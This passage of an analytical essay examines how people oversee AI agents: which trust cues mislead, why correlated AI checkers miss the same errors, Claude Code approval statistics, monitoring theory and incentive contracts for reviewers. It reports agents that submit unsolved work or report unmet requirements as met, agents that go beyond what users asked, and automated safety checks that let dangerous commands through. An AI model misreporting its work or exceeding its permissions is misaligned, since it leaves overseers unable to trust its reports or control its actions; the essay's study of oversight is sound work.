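- **Penalties for lying.** A large enough penalty makes a lie cost the speaker more than it gains.
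- **A threat of verification.** In the model, the listener hears the truth with probability v, whatever the speaker says. The chance of hearing a true statement rises to v + (1 − v)c. If c is 30% and v is 50%, that is 65%, so the advice becomes worth following.
- **Costly effort.** If speaking costs something, a speaker will bother only when the outcome matters enough to them. The campaign against the Californian energy measure, which the utilities largely funded, spent almost $30 million, which showed voters how much the utilities cared.

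Lupia and McCubbins tested the model by paying people $1 for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told the participants "heads" or "tails". Hidden die rolls determined what the adviser knew and whether the adviser earned money when the participants were right or when they were wrong. Some rounds added a penalty, verification or a charge for speaking. According to Burnett and colleagues, the experiments further supported Lupia's earlier findings.

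The model separates being persuaded from choosing well. A listener who wrongly believes that the speaker is knowledgeable and friendly will follow bad advice. Choosing well therefore requires either accurate beliefs about the speaker or institutions that make those beliefs matter less.

Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, found that cues don't help everyone. They had people vote in mock presidential campaigns and tracked what information each person looked at. Almost everyone used shortcuts at times, such as a candidate's party, endorsements, poll results or appearance, and used them more when the choice was complex. These shortcuts generally made people who knew a lot about politics more likely to vote for the candidate they would have chosen with full information, but made novices less likely to do so.

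Shortcuts can lead people to make wrong assumptions. A voter might infer from the label "Republican" that a candidate opposes abortion, but Christine Todd Whitman, a Republican former governor of New Jersey, did not. People who follow politics are more likely to know about such exceptions, though Lau and Redlawsk constructed a case in which shortcuts misled experts.

This qualifies Lupia's result without contradicting it. Any driver paying high premiums could guess what the insurers' support for a measure meant. Many cues about AI are harder to interpret, and they may mislead the people who need them most. "All tests passed" is useful to a reviewer who knows what the tests cover, but a newcomer may take it to mean that the code works.

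### Cues an AI system can satisfy while wrong

An AI system can satisfy every one of the usual cues and still be wrong, though some are much harder to satisfy than others.

| Cue | Why it might deserve trust | How the output can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent explanation | From a person, a detailed account usually takes knowledge and effort | A model can explain a wrong answer just as cheaply |
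| Stated confidence | A person who is confidently wrong loses credibility | The agent may sound confident about everything and pays no penalty |
| Passed tests | Running the code verifies part of its behaviour | The error lies outside what the tests cover |
| Benchmark score | Outsiders can repeat the measurement | The user's task differs from the benchmark, or the model has already seen the answers |
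| Developer's reputation | Errors that customers notice cost the developer business | Customers don't notice the error or can't trace it |
| Second AI's verdict | Another system has examined the output | The second system makes the same mistake |

Lupia and McCubbins's conditions mostly protect against lies, but an AI can also make false statements by mistake. An agent may pursue exactly what the user wants and still misread a web page. Common interests and penalties don't prevent such mistakes, so the overseer also has to judge whether the system is likely to have the right answer.

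Fluency and confidence are the least informative cues. A developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* estimated that an agent's account of why it did something is wrong 10% of the time, and added, "It is very confident, so you don't get to know." If the agent sounds equally sure of its good and bad changes, its confidence doesn't change the odds that a given change is good. An announcement that the work is finished can be just as uninformative. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports on a model that submitted work in 100% of its trials, though an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them. Because the model always submitted, a submission was no evidence that it had solved the task.

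Passed tests are the strongest cue in the table because they involve verification. Code cannot pass a well-written test without doing what the test requires. This holds only if the agent cannot weaken the tests, and only for errors the tests would expose. One interviewed developer would stop reading the code if people took full responsibility for the test cases and could guarantee that they captured everything the designer wanted. But then somebody has to inspect the tests, and the guarantee is hard to give.

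Benchmark scores and reputations are the same for every output of a given model. A good score can justify a lower starting estimate of the error rate, but it cannot help a reviewer find the ten bad changes in a thousand. The benchmark also has to measure the right thing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a benchmark question about shipping prices whose official answer assumes that the parcel is not going to a home, because pricing home delivery means ticking an extra box. An agent that made the same assumption would get full marks but give the wrong price to someone sending a parcel to a home.

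Errors can damage a developer's reputation and drive customers away, but only if customers discover them. A developer whose model makes obvious mistakes may therefore lose business faster than one whose model makes subtle but expensive ones.

### What overseers of agents look at

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check an agent that browses the web for them. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran several tasks at once and could watch the agent, read its log or take over. The result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten searches for tuna recipes and ten of twelve comparisons between aquarium tickets and annual passes.

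In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the pizza task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed this, but the agent had added only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

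In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks also differed between summaries, which may explain some of the gap.

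Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But a sensible process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can follow a good plan and misread one page. Other participants said the answer came with supporting evidence, and some had not opened all of it.

In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full log and compared this version with the ordinary log. Participants who spotted an error did so faster with the checklist, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the checklist raised their average confidence in those answers from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

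With the ordinary log, participants' own doubts were a useful cue. Among the answers they accepted, their confidence averaged 5.0 for right answers and 3.6 for wrong ones. With the checklist, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8, so their confidence no longer separated right from wrong. The numbers are small and the size of the effect is uncertain, but a plausible cause is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account of its work. When the agent wrongly reported a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick that looked like verification but only repeated the agent's claim.

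Software developers use similar cues. The 17 experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 12 of them from one company, described four shortcuts for reviewing finished work:

- They judge the work by the agent's plan, on the assumption that the agent followed it.
- They take passed tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.
- They skim outputs, explanations and summaries of changes for anything that looks wrong.
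- They trust the agent when they are working with something unfamiliar.

The first shortcut has the same weakness as the flowchart, since a good plan doesn't show that the agent carried it out. Skimming works for errors that are visible at a glance. The fourth is the most worrying in light of Lau and Redlawsk's results, because people rely on the agent where they are novices. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The developer spent the time needed for a full inspection, but someone new to a language may catch few errors, so they may in effect have been judging the code by whether it looked professional.

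The developers don't use shortcuts everywhere. One reads and approves every line of code that is going into a larger system, while another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes built for a demonstration. This is consistent with the checking threshold, since an error in a prototype does little harm. Some also treat an unusually long run as a warning sign, because they have seen agents start to do things nobody asked for after half an hour or an hour. An advantage of this cue is that it doesn't depend on the agent's description of its own work. However, the interviews only show what developers say they do, so we can't tell from them how many errors the developers miss.

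### When a second AI makes the same mistakes

One developer in those interviews gives two different agents the same prompt and feels more confident when their reports are similar. That confidence is justified only if the agents rarely make the same mistakes.

Suppose the company adds a second AI to its warning system. Tested alone, it also flags 90% of bad changes and 5% of good ones. If the two AIs' errors are independent, the second catches nine of the ten bad changes that the first missed. That leaves one bad change among about 8,900 unflagged ones. This rate is below the company's threshold of 1 in 8,000, so the company can stop reading unflagged changes.

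But the second AI may have learned from much the same data and tend to miss the same errors. It might catch 88 of the 90 bad changes that the first system caught and only two of the ten that it missed. Its catch rate would still be 90%, but eight bad changes would remain, or about 1 in 1,100. If the company assumes the two AIs' errors are independent and stops reading the changes, it saves about $4,500 in reviewers' time and loses $32,000 from bad changes that the reviewers would have caught.

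How often two systems agree is a poor guide to how much the second one adds. Two graders that passed everything would always agree, but they would catch no errors. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, two AI graders both pass 85 items out of 100, both fail five and disagree on ten. They agree on 90 items, but because each passes 90, they would agree on about 82 even if their verdicts were unrelated.

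*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna et al., 2026) analyses the same problem between a person and an AI. It measures what the AI adds by how much better the person could decide with the AI's information and their own than with their own alone. An accurate AI adds little if it mostly repeats what the person already knows. It can even do harm if the person counts the shared evidence twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

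For example, suppose 1 change in 20 is bad after an update, and bad changes pass the tests a third as often as good ones. A change that passes then has about a 1 in 58 chance of being bad. This is above the reviewer's threshold of 1 in 80, so they should read the change. Now suppose a second AI approves it only because it passed the tests. The approval adds no information, but a reviewer who treats it as independent evidence as strong as the tests will estimate the chance at about 1 in 172 and wrongly skip the reading.

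In Amin and colleagues' model, the harm depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. When overlap is low, the AI helps even a person who ignores the overlap. At intermediate levels, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them. When overlap is high, it is always best for either the person or the AI to decide alone. The model assumes that people don't learn to correct for the overlap, so training them to do so could change these results.

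Human reviewers may also miss the same problems the AI does. The $32,000 figure is based on reviewers catching 80% of the eight bad changes that both systems missed. If those changes were so subtle that reviewers caught only 10%, reading all the unflagged changes would cost slightly more than it saved. The company would be right to stop reading, but it would still face about $40,000 in losses and would need a different kind of check.

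Catalini and colleagues assume that similar AI systems share many blind spots, but a company can measure how much the two systems it uses overlap. It can collect errors that the first system missed and count how many the second catches, which is more informative than the second system's score on a general test. It can also give the second system different evidence. An AI that only reads the agent's explanation of a change may repeat the agent's misunderstanding, but it could discover the mistake by applying the change to a copy of the server and watching what happens.

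## What reviewers of AI systems actually do

A reviewer who approves a harmful command without reading it may have been careless, or may have correctly judged that commands like it aren't worth reading and been unlucky this time. The miss looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell whether reviewers are being rational by counting the errors they miss.

### What an optimal monitor would have done

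Engineers met this problem decades ago with pilots and plant operators monitoring automated equipment. When an operator missed a fault, investigators often blamed complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that someone watching several instruments will miss some faults however well they divide their attention. They proposed comparing the operator with an optimal monitor, who checks each instrument as often as the chance of a fault and the consequences of missing it justify. A missed fault shows complacency only if the optimal monitor would have looked. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes them as saying that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

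An optimal monitor deciding whether to read a single command follows the checking threshold, c/(qL). If the chance that the command is harmful is below that threshold, a reviewer who skips it is not being complacent, even if the command then deletes a database.

Working out what the optimal monitor would do can be difficult. In the 1960s John Senders tried to do this for people watching a bank of dials. An observer has to look at a fast-moving pointer more often than a slow one, and a theorem from signal processing sets the minimum at two looks for every cycle of the pointer's fastest movement. In an experiment with six dials, participants looked at the slow dials more often than the theorem requires and at the fast ones less often.

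Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, repeated this with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, and got similar results. Whether the students looked at a dial depended on where its pointer was and how fast it was moving, rather than on a fixed schedule. This was sensible because their task was to report pointers crossing a line. Their looking also matched the theorem more closely when the fast dials were in the middle of the display instead of at its edges, so judging the students by the theorem alone would partly have measured the effect of the layout.

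Whether it is a mistake to check reliable automation less often can depend on which model of optimal monitoring is used. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of the tasks is automated. In that model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, so checking less because the automation is reliable is a mistake. In the formula for checking on a running agent, the best interval between checks is longer when errors are rarer, so checking less is correct. When the paper applied its model to earlier data, people with highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but improved with time, which is not what one would expect of people growing complacent.

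*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. An optimal monitor would also check the automated task less in those conditions, because checking it takes attention away from the other work.

### What Claude Code users approve

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made the automated check the default. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval.

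Many users had chosen to see fewer permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

The 97% approval rate alone can't show that many users click through by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If 97% of commands are harmless, someone who reads every one with perfect judgement will also approve 97%.

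An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many each caught that the other let through, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

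| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having the testers review commands after the automated check would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The gain was small because testers refused only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

The testers' refusal rate also fell as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

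Anthropic then studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to have their data used this way. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a production database, or worse. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

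This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose which mode to work in, and those who kept manual approval may have had different projects and habits. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the gap could appear even if both modes were equally safe.

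The check's 89% catch rate probably also depends on the kind of danger. Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In the cases it missed, the check usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which limits the damage from missed errors instead of trying to catch more of them.

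### Were the testers wrong to approve?

The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they would have lost little or nothing if a dangerous command had wiped the test environment. With L close to zero, the checking threshold is so high that no error rate would make reading the command worthwhile. By Moray and Inagaki's test, most of the 910 testers who approved the command may not have been complacent.

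Developers working on their own code would not necessarily do much better than the testers. They have more to lose, but they also have a deadline and a task they want finished. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which gave them some reason to be careful. So the share of dangerous commands that ordinary users catch could be higher or lower than 13.6%.

The figure also combines two quantities that are separate in the checking threshold: how many people inspected the command and how many of those recognised the danger. If inspection reveals a dangerous command 80% of the time, about 17% of the testers inspected it. Most never looked, and higher stakes might change that. If inspection reveals it only 40% of the time, about 34% inspected it, but more than half of those saw nothing wrong, which is a problem of skill or of how the prompt presents the command.

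Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but so could learning. A tester who has seen fifty harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, like the reviewer who stopped reading after 60 clean inspections. The fall could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between testers who saw it early and others who saw it late. Unless its position was random, the late group may include more people who click quickly and so get through more prompts.

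Bringing the testers back the next morning could separate fatigue from learning. If they were tired, they should catch 17% again. If they had learned that the prompts were harmless, they should still catch about 5%, unless somebody told them that the agent had changed.

The difference between plans and commands is better evidence that users choose where to look, because someone who generally trusts the machine would approve both. A plan is worth reading because it covers many actions, a bad one can waste an hour of work, and the user is the best judge of whether it describes what they wanted. Suppose reading a plan takes two minutes, worth $1, and a bad plan wastes $15 of the user's time. If 39% of plans need changing and the user notices four out of five of these, reading a plan saves about $4.70 on average. A command would have to be very dangerous, or bad quite often, to be worth the same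 effort.

Still, the two percentages measure different things. A user may reject a safe plan because they have thought of something better, so a rejection doesn't always mean the user caught an error. Also, people who ask an agent for a plan may already be more careful than average.

Whether real users should check an AI system's commands depends on its error rate, which is hard to find out. Suppose a developer's time is worth $30 an hour, and they need three minutes to check a command and catch 80% of the bad ones. If a bad command would cost them $500, checking is worthwhile only if more than 1 in 267 commands are bad. If it would cost $5,000, the threshold is 1 in 2,667. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the developer is right to click "approve" without checking in the first case but not in the second.

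The number of blocked actions doesn't show the error rate either. At the payroll company Gusto, the automated check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. In Anthropic's earlier test, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of containing a block.

The rules that users write to avoid prompts suggest a different mistake. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command outright, and another 43% allow any command that starts a program such as Python, which in practice is nearly as permissive. Some of these users presumably know that and don't mind, but others probably believe they have given a narrow permission. A person who underestimates what they are agreeing to is not rationally ignorant of the risk, because they have based their decision on the wrong estimate of the potential loss.

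### When checking gets cheaper or pays better

If people skip checks because of the effort, they should check more when checking is easier or when a right answer pays more. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in five experiments with 731 participants. Earlier studies had found that people accept an AI's wrong answers just as often when the AI explains itself, and many researchers had attributed this to the way people think. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations had been too much work to check.

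Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anybody who followed it could find the mistake.

The highlighting made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small mazes, because they could easily solve these mazes themselves. It made no clear difference in medium-sized mazes either, although the researchers had predicted it would. In the largest mazes, 50 by 50 squares, people with the highlighting accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Giving the same route in words ("left, up, right, up") didn't help, because following the words took about as much effort as solving the maze.

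The researchers then made the AI's mistakes as easy to see as they could by changing the colour of the route after it crossed a wall. On average, the 15 participants who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong suggestions. The group was small, but the result goes against the idea that some blind acceptance is unavoidable.

Another experiment paid each of 114 participants 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher. With the AI wrong one time in five, a check that always finds the right exit is worth 10 cents at the higher reward and 0.2 cents at the lower. At the researchers' basic rate of $4 for 20 minutes, those amounts equal half a minute's pay and less than a second's pay.

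These results show that people respond to effort and reward in the direction the theory predicts, but not that they check the right amount. Someone who checks far too little may still check slightly more when the reward goes up. Making a check easier also helps only if the easier check can still reveal the error. The explanations in the maze tasks always exposed the mistake, but an agent's account of its own work may not. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people a checklist that relied on such an account, people became more confident in wrong answers.

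A newer experiment found that people respond to incentives even when these discourage them from relying on an AI that is better than they are. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) offered participants a bonus for solving tasks themselves instead of accepting the AI's recommendation. A flat bonus lowered the share of recommendations they relied on from 22% to 15% where they were better than the AI, and from 73% to 30% where the AI was better. A bonus that varied between recommendations lowered the shares to 13% and 52%, respectively.

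Some participants admitted to solving tasks only for the money, even when they agreed with the AI. A cost-benefit account predicts this, because they earned the bonus for doing the work, whether or not it improved the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, had paid for correct answers.

In these experiments each person worked alone. Developers see what their colleagues do, and if everyone around them ships code unread, reading it may start to look like a waste of time. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who influence one another. In the settings it tested, making verification easier did not reduce the harm from misplaced reliance, because people were still influenced by others' habits. Making verification visible to others worked much better, and in its strongest form led almost everybody to verify. The simulation simplifies verification,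 so a company can't use it to predict how large the effect would be. But it suggests why a tool that makes checking easier might work in the laboratory and help less in an office.

### The recruiters and the better AI

A well-known experiment from before ChatGPT seems to show that a better AI leads to worse decisions. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, sets out a model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves. A very good AI can then produce worse results than a mediocre one, because the person stops contributing. To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each.

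According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, recruiters worked with no AI or with a "perfect," "good" or "bad" one, which was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, respectively. They knew which kind they had. Those with the bad AI spent longer on each application and outperformed those with the good one. In Ethan Mollick's popular account, published in Big Think, recruiters with better AI put in less effort and blindly followed its recommendations.

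Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, went back to the working paper's results and found a much smaller difference. On Collins's reading, the recruiters' accuracy was:

| AI support | AI's own accuracy | Recruiter's accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Bad AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Good AI | 85% | 74.4% |

The two groups with an AI differed in accuracy by only one percentage point. The result that clearly favoured the bad AI used a different measure, which accounted for the recruiters' confidence in each decision, and it was barely statistically significant. Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several ways. One was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other was said to have performed "well" and made "some". Nobody can tell which of these words, if any, changed the recruiters' behaviour, and Collins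 doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear in a repeat of the experiment.

Recruiters with the good AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They were right 74.4% of the time, so they must have overruled it in more than one case in ten, and most of the time they were wrong to. Collins thinks they should have scrutinized its recommendations less.

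The recruiters spent less time on each résumé when the AI was better, as an optimal monitor would, and Collins finds that part of the result more believable. Their mistake was to read less and still overrule an AI that was right more often than they were. A reviewer who has decided not to look closely should normally accept the recommendation, because they have nothing better to go on.

Collins concludes that companies should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That seems right for these résumés, where one wrong decision matters about as much as another, but less clear for an agent that can delete a database. A reviewer who wrongly refuses ten harmless commands and stops one disastrous one will look inaccurate and may still have saved the company a lot of money.

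### Losing the ability to check

The calculations so far use a fixed catch rate for each reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the work of overseeing lowers this rate, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when they have to step in.

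Agents could make their reviewers worse at catching errors. A developer who no longer writes code becomes less able to notice what looks wrong in it, and a beginner who starts out with an agent may never learn to. Someone who only approves steps also loses track of what the agent has done, and can't judge whether the next step makes sense without going back over everything before it. Checking then takes more work and catches a smaller share of errors.

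Suppose the reviewer of server changes used to catch 80% of bad changes but, after a year of approving them unread, would catch only 40%. Their checking threshold doubles from 1 in 80 to 1 in 40. If an update to the agent then raises the error rate to 1 in 50, the reviewer has no reason to start reading again, even if somebody tells them about the update, though they would have had reason to before their skill declined. The company still gains from having the changes read, but only half as much as before.

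A reviewer who thought ahead would read some changes just to stay in practice. But they have little reason to do so if they expect to change jobs, or if the company bears most of the loss from their declining skill. So decisions that are each rational for the reviewer can leave the company with nobody able to check the changes.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make the AI worse. Developers train many AI systems on human feedback and may count approvals as a sign of success. A tired reviewer approves whatever reads smoothly. If those approvals go back into training, the system learns to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which reviewers scrutinize even less. The error rate would then depend on how carefully people had reviewed the system earlier, and one person's skipped check would affect everyone who uses the next version.

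The evidence for all this is suggestive at best. The article is a position paper that relies on other people's research, much of it about people who use AI to do a task rather than people who review an agent's work. One study it cites found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with the help of a language model. They may have been thinking less at the time, but this doesn't show that they became worse at spotting errors. To establish the main claim, researchers would have to test the same reviewers on the same kinds of error before and after months of overseeing agents, and compare them with people who kept doing the work by hand.

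The authors consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The first point is stronger, because a person can usually go back after following a bad search result but may not be able to undo a deletion they authorised. Still, users who reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands have adapted to some extent, since they have at least worked out where their judgement is most useful.

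### Telling the causes apart

An overseer may miss an error because looking wasn't worth it, they were tired, they trusted the AI too much, or they could no longer recognise the error. The remedies an employer might try affect these causes differently.

| Cause of the miss | Raise the reviewer's stake | Give them a rest | Tell them the true error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking wasn't worth it | They look more | Little change | They look more only if the rate is above their threshold |
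| Fatigue | Some improvement, which may not last | They recover | Little change |
| Misplaced trust | Some improvement if they start to doubt the AI | Little change | They look more |
| Lost skill | They look more but still miss errors | Little change | They look more but still miss errors |

The maze experiments fit the first row, since people checked more when the stakes were higher and when checking took less effort. The gap between plans and commands also fits, as does the time recruiters saved with a better AI. None of these findings requires us to assume that people are lazy or that machines have some special sway over them.

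Other findings don't fit this explanation. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment were examining the images anyway, so their errors came from misplaced trust in the AI. The recruiters who overruled an AI that outperformed them trusted it too little. And a developer who lets every Python command run, believing this is a narrow permission, has misunderstood the risk, which rest or extra pay wouldn't correct.

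The drop in the testers' refusals over a session could belong in either of the first two rows, and employers who monitor their reviewers will face the same ambiguity. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, as a sign of fading attention. But a reviewer who has correctly learned that an agent is reliable would produce the same pattern. Another of their signals, whether reviewers still take longer over complicated actions than simple ones, is more useful. Someone who is choosing where to look should still take longer over the complicated ones however reliable the agent has become, while someone who is clicking by reflex will approve both equally fast. Planting known errors among the real ones would show more directly what reviewers miss, but finding out why would take a second test, after a rest or with a higher stake.

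## Keeping reviewers attentive when errors are rare

An employer can pay someone to check an AI's work but usually sees only the result. If an output is correct, the reviewer may have read it carefully, or the AI may have got it right without help. As the AI becomes more reliable, the results reveal less about the reviewer's effort, so it becomes harder to base pay on that effort.

### A worker who can delegate

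*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI. If the worker uses the AI, they also choose how much effort to put into checking its output. The employer cares more than the worker does about whether the task succeeds.

In the model, a detection curve φ(s) gives the chance that a worker who puts effort s into checking notices an error. The curve starts at zero and flattens as it rises, because the obvious errors turn up first. It does the job of the catch rate q, except that the worker now chooses how high q is. The worker's net gain from checking is the verification surplus,

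pGφ(s) − C(s)

where p is the AI's error rate, G is what the worker gains by redoing a task that the AI got wrong, and C(s) is the cost of the effort. The worker picks the s that makes this largest. If even the first moment of checking costs more than it brings in, the best s is zero.

In the paper's example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI at 65%. A success instead of a failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. Working by hand raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, which is worth 1.4 points to the worker, so they do it only if the effort is a smaller burden than that. For a slightly slower worker, the effort slightly outweighs the gain, so they give every task to the AI. If this worker would also catch fewer than about 24% of the AI's errors even with their best effort, they don't check its work at all.

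So a tiny difference in speed separates someone who does everything by hand from someone who passes on the AI's work unread. The employer's value from the task falls from about 7.1 points to 4.9, below the example's standard of 6.4 for acceptable work. The change is abrupt because the worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of work they delegate, so they gain most by delegating all of it if they gain from delegating any. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the share delegated, the worker delegates only part of the work over some range, and the change is smoother. A large workforce would also change more gradually than one person, since its members would switch at different points.

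A better AI can leave the employer worse off. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. A worker for whom the task takes 1 point of effort used to do it by hand, but now delegates it to the AI. If the worker doesn't check the AI's output, the success rate on the task falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer's value falls from 7.2 points to 6.2.

This model assumes that everyone judges the AI accurately. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, study a similar choice by workers who may misjudge it. Workers who overrate the AI cut their effort so much that, over some range of AI capability, a more capable AI reduces their combined output. Workers who underrate it spend too long on each task, but this can suit an employer who wants more care than they would otherwise take.

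Huang and colleagues use one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases to show how their model could be applied to real data. The clinician got 17 cases completely right when working alone and 15 with the AI's help, which cut the time by about a third. The AI alone got 14. This looks like the tradeoff the model describes, but a difference of two cases is too small to show that the AI made the clinician less accurate.

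### Why rarer errors cost more to catch

Suppose the employer pays a reward R for each item that turns out right. Reading an item changes the outcome only if the AI made an error and the reviewer notices it, so reading raises the expected reward by pqR. The reviewer will read only if that is at least c, so the employer has to offer

R = c/(pq)

This is the checking threshold rearranged, with the reward as the reviewer's stake. If reading costs the reviewer 50 cents and catches 80% of errors, the reward must be $62.50 per correct item when 1% of items are bad, and $6,250 when 0.01% are bad.

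Almost all of that money rewards the AI's accuracy. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who approves everything unread earns an average of $61.88 an item, and one who reads everything earns $62.38, which is just enough extra to cover the 50 cents that reading costs.

Reading a server change at that error rate saves the company $40, 80 times what it costs the reviewer, but the company won't pay $62 for it. Under this contract, the company would pay for reading only if more than about 1 in 80 changes were bad. If it could see whether the reviewer was reading and pay for that directly, it would pay whenever more than 1 in 8,000 changes were bad, which is the usual threshold.

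Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton, their business school, a rational firm may respond by delaying its use of advanced AI, by relying on the AI entirely and accepting some failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. The server example shows how the last option could be rational. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, the company would pay about $31 in rewards for each change and lose $20 to errors that the reviewer misses. With a better AI that is wrong 1.25% of the time, the losses would fall to $12.50 but the rewards would rise to about $50, leaving the company $11 worse off per change.

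Economists had found similar effects before. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) found that an employer who wants effort from a person may invest less in the AI's reliability. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025), better AI can raise what a firm has to pay its staff, because investments then succeed more often even when the staff shirk.

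Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct items, and reviewers care only about their average pay, then keeping effort above any fixed level requires pay that grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Spot checks don't help, because an employer who verifies only one item in ten has to offer ten times the reward for each item checked.

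The other result covers every scheme in which pay depends only on which final outputs were right, including bonuses for overall accuracy and for agreeing with other reviewers. For reviewers who care only about average pay, the payment must still grow at least in proportion to log(1/p). This minimum also has no upper limit, but it grows far more slowly. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, log(1/p) only doubles.

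The proof requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the rate can spend less by paying for batches. At a 1% error rate, it could offer $111 for a batch of 100 items if every one is right. A reviewer who reads them all earns the bonus 82% of the time, and one who reads none earns it 37% of the time. The difference is worth about $50, enough to cover the cost of reading the batch. The employer pays about 90 cents an item instead of $62.

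But at an error rate of 0.01%, the batch would have to contain about 10,000 items, which would take a month of full-time reading at a minute each. Even a careful reviewer would lose the whole month's bonus almost one time in five. Somebody would also have to confirm that all 10,000 items were right, which is the same work the reviewer was hired to do.

### Fines, liability and bounties

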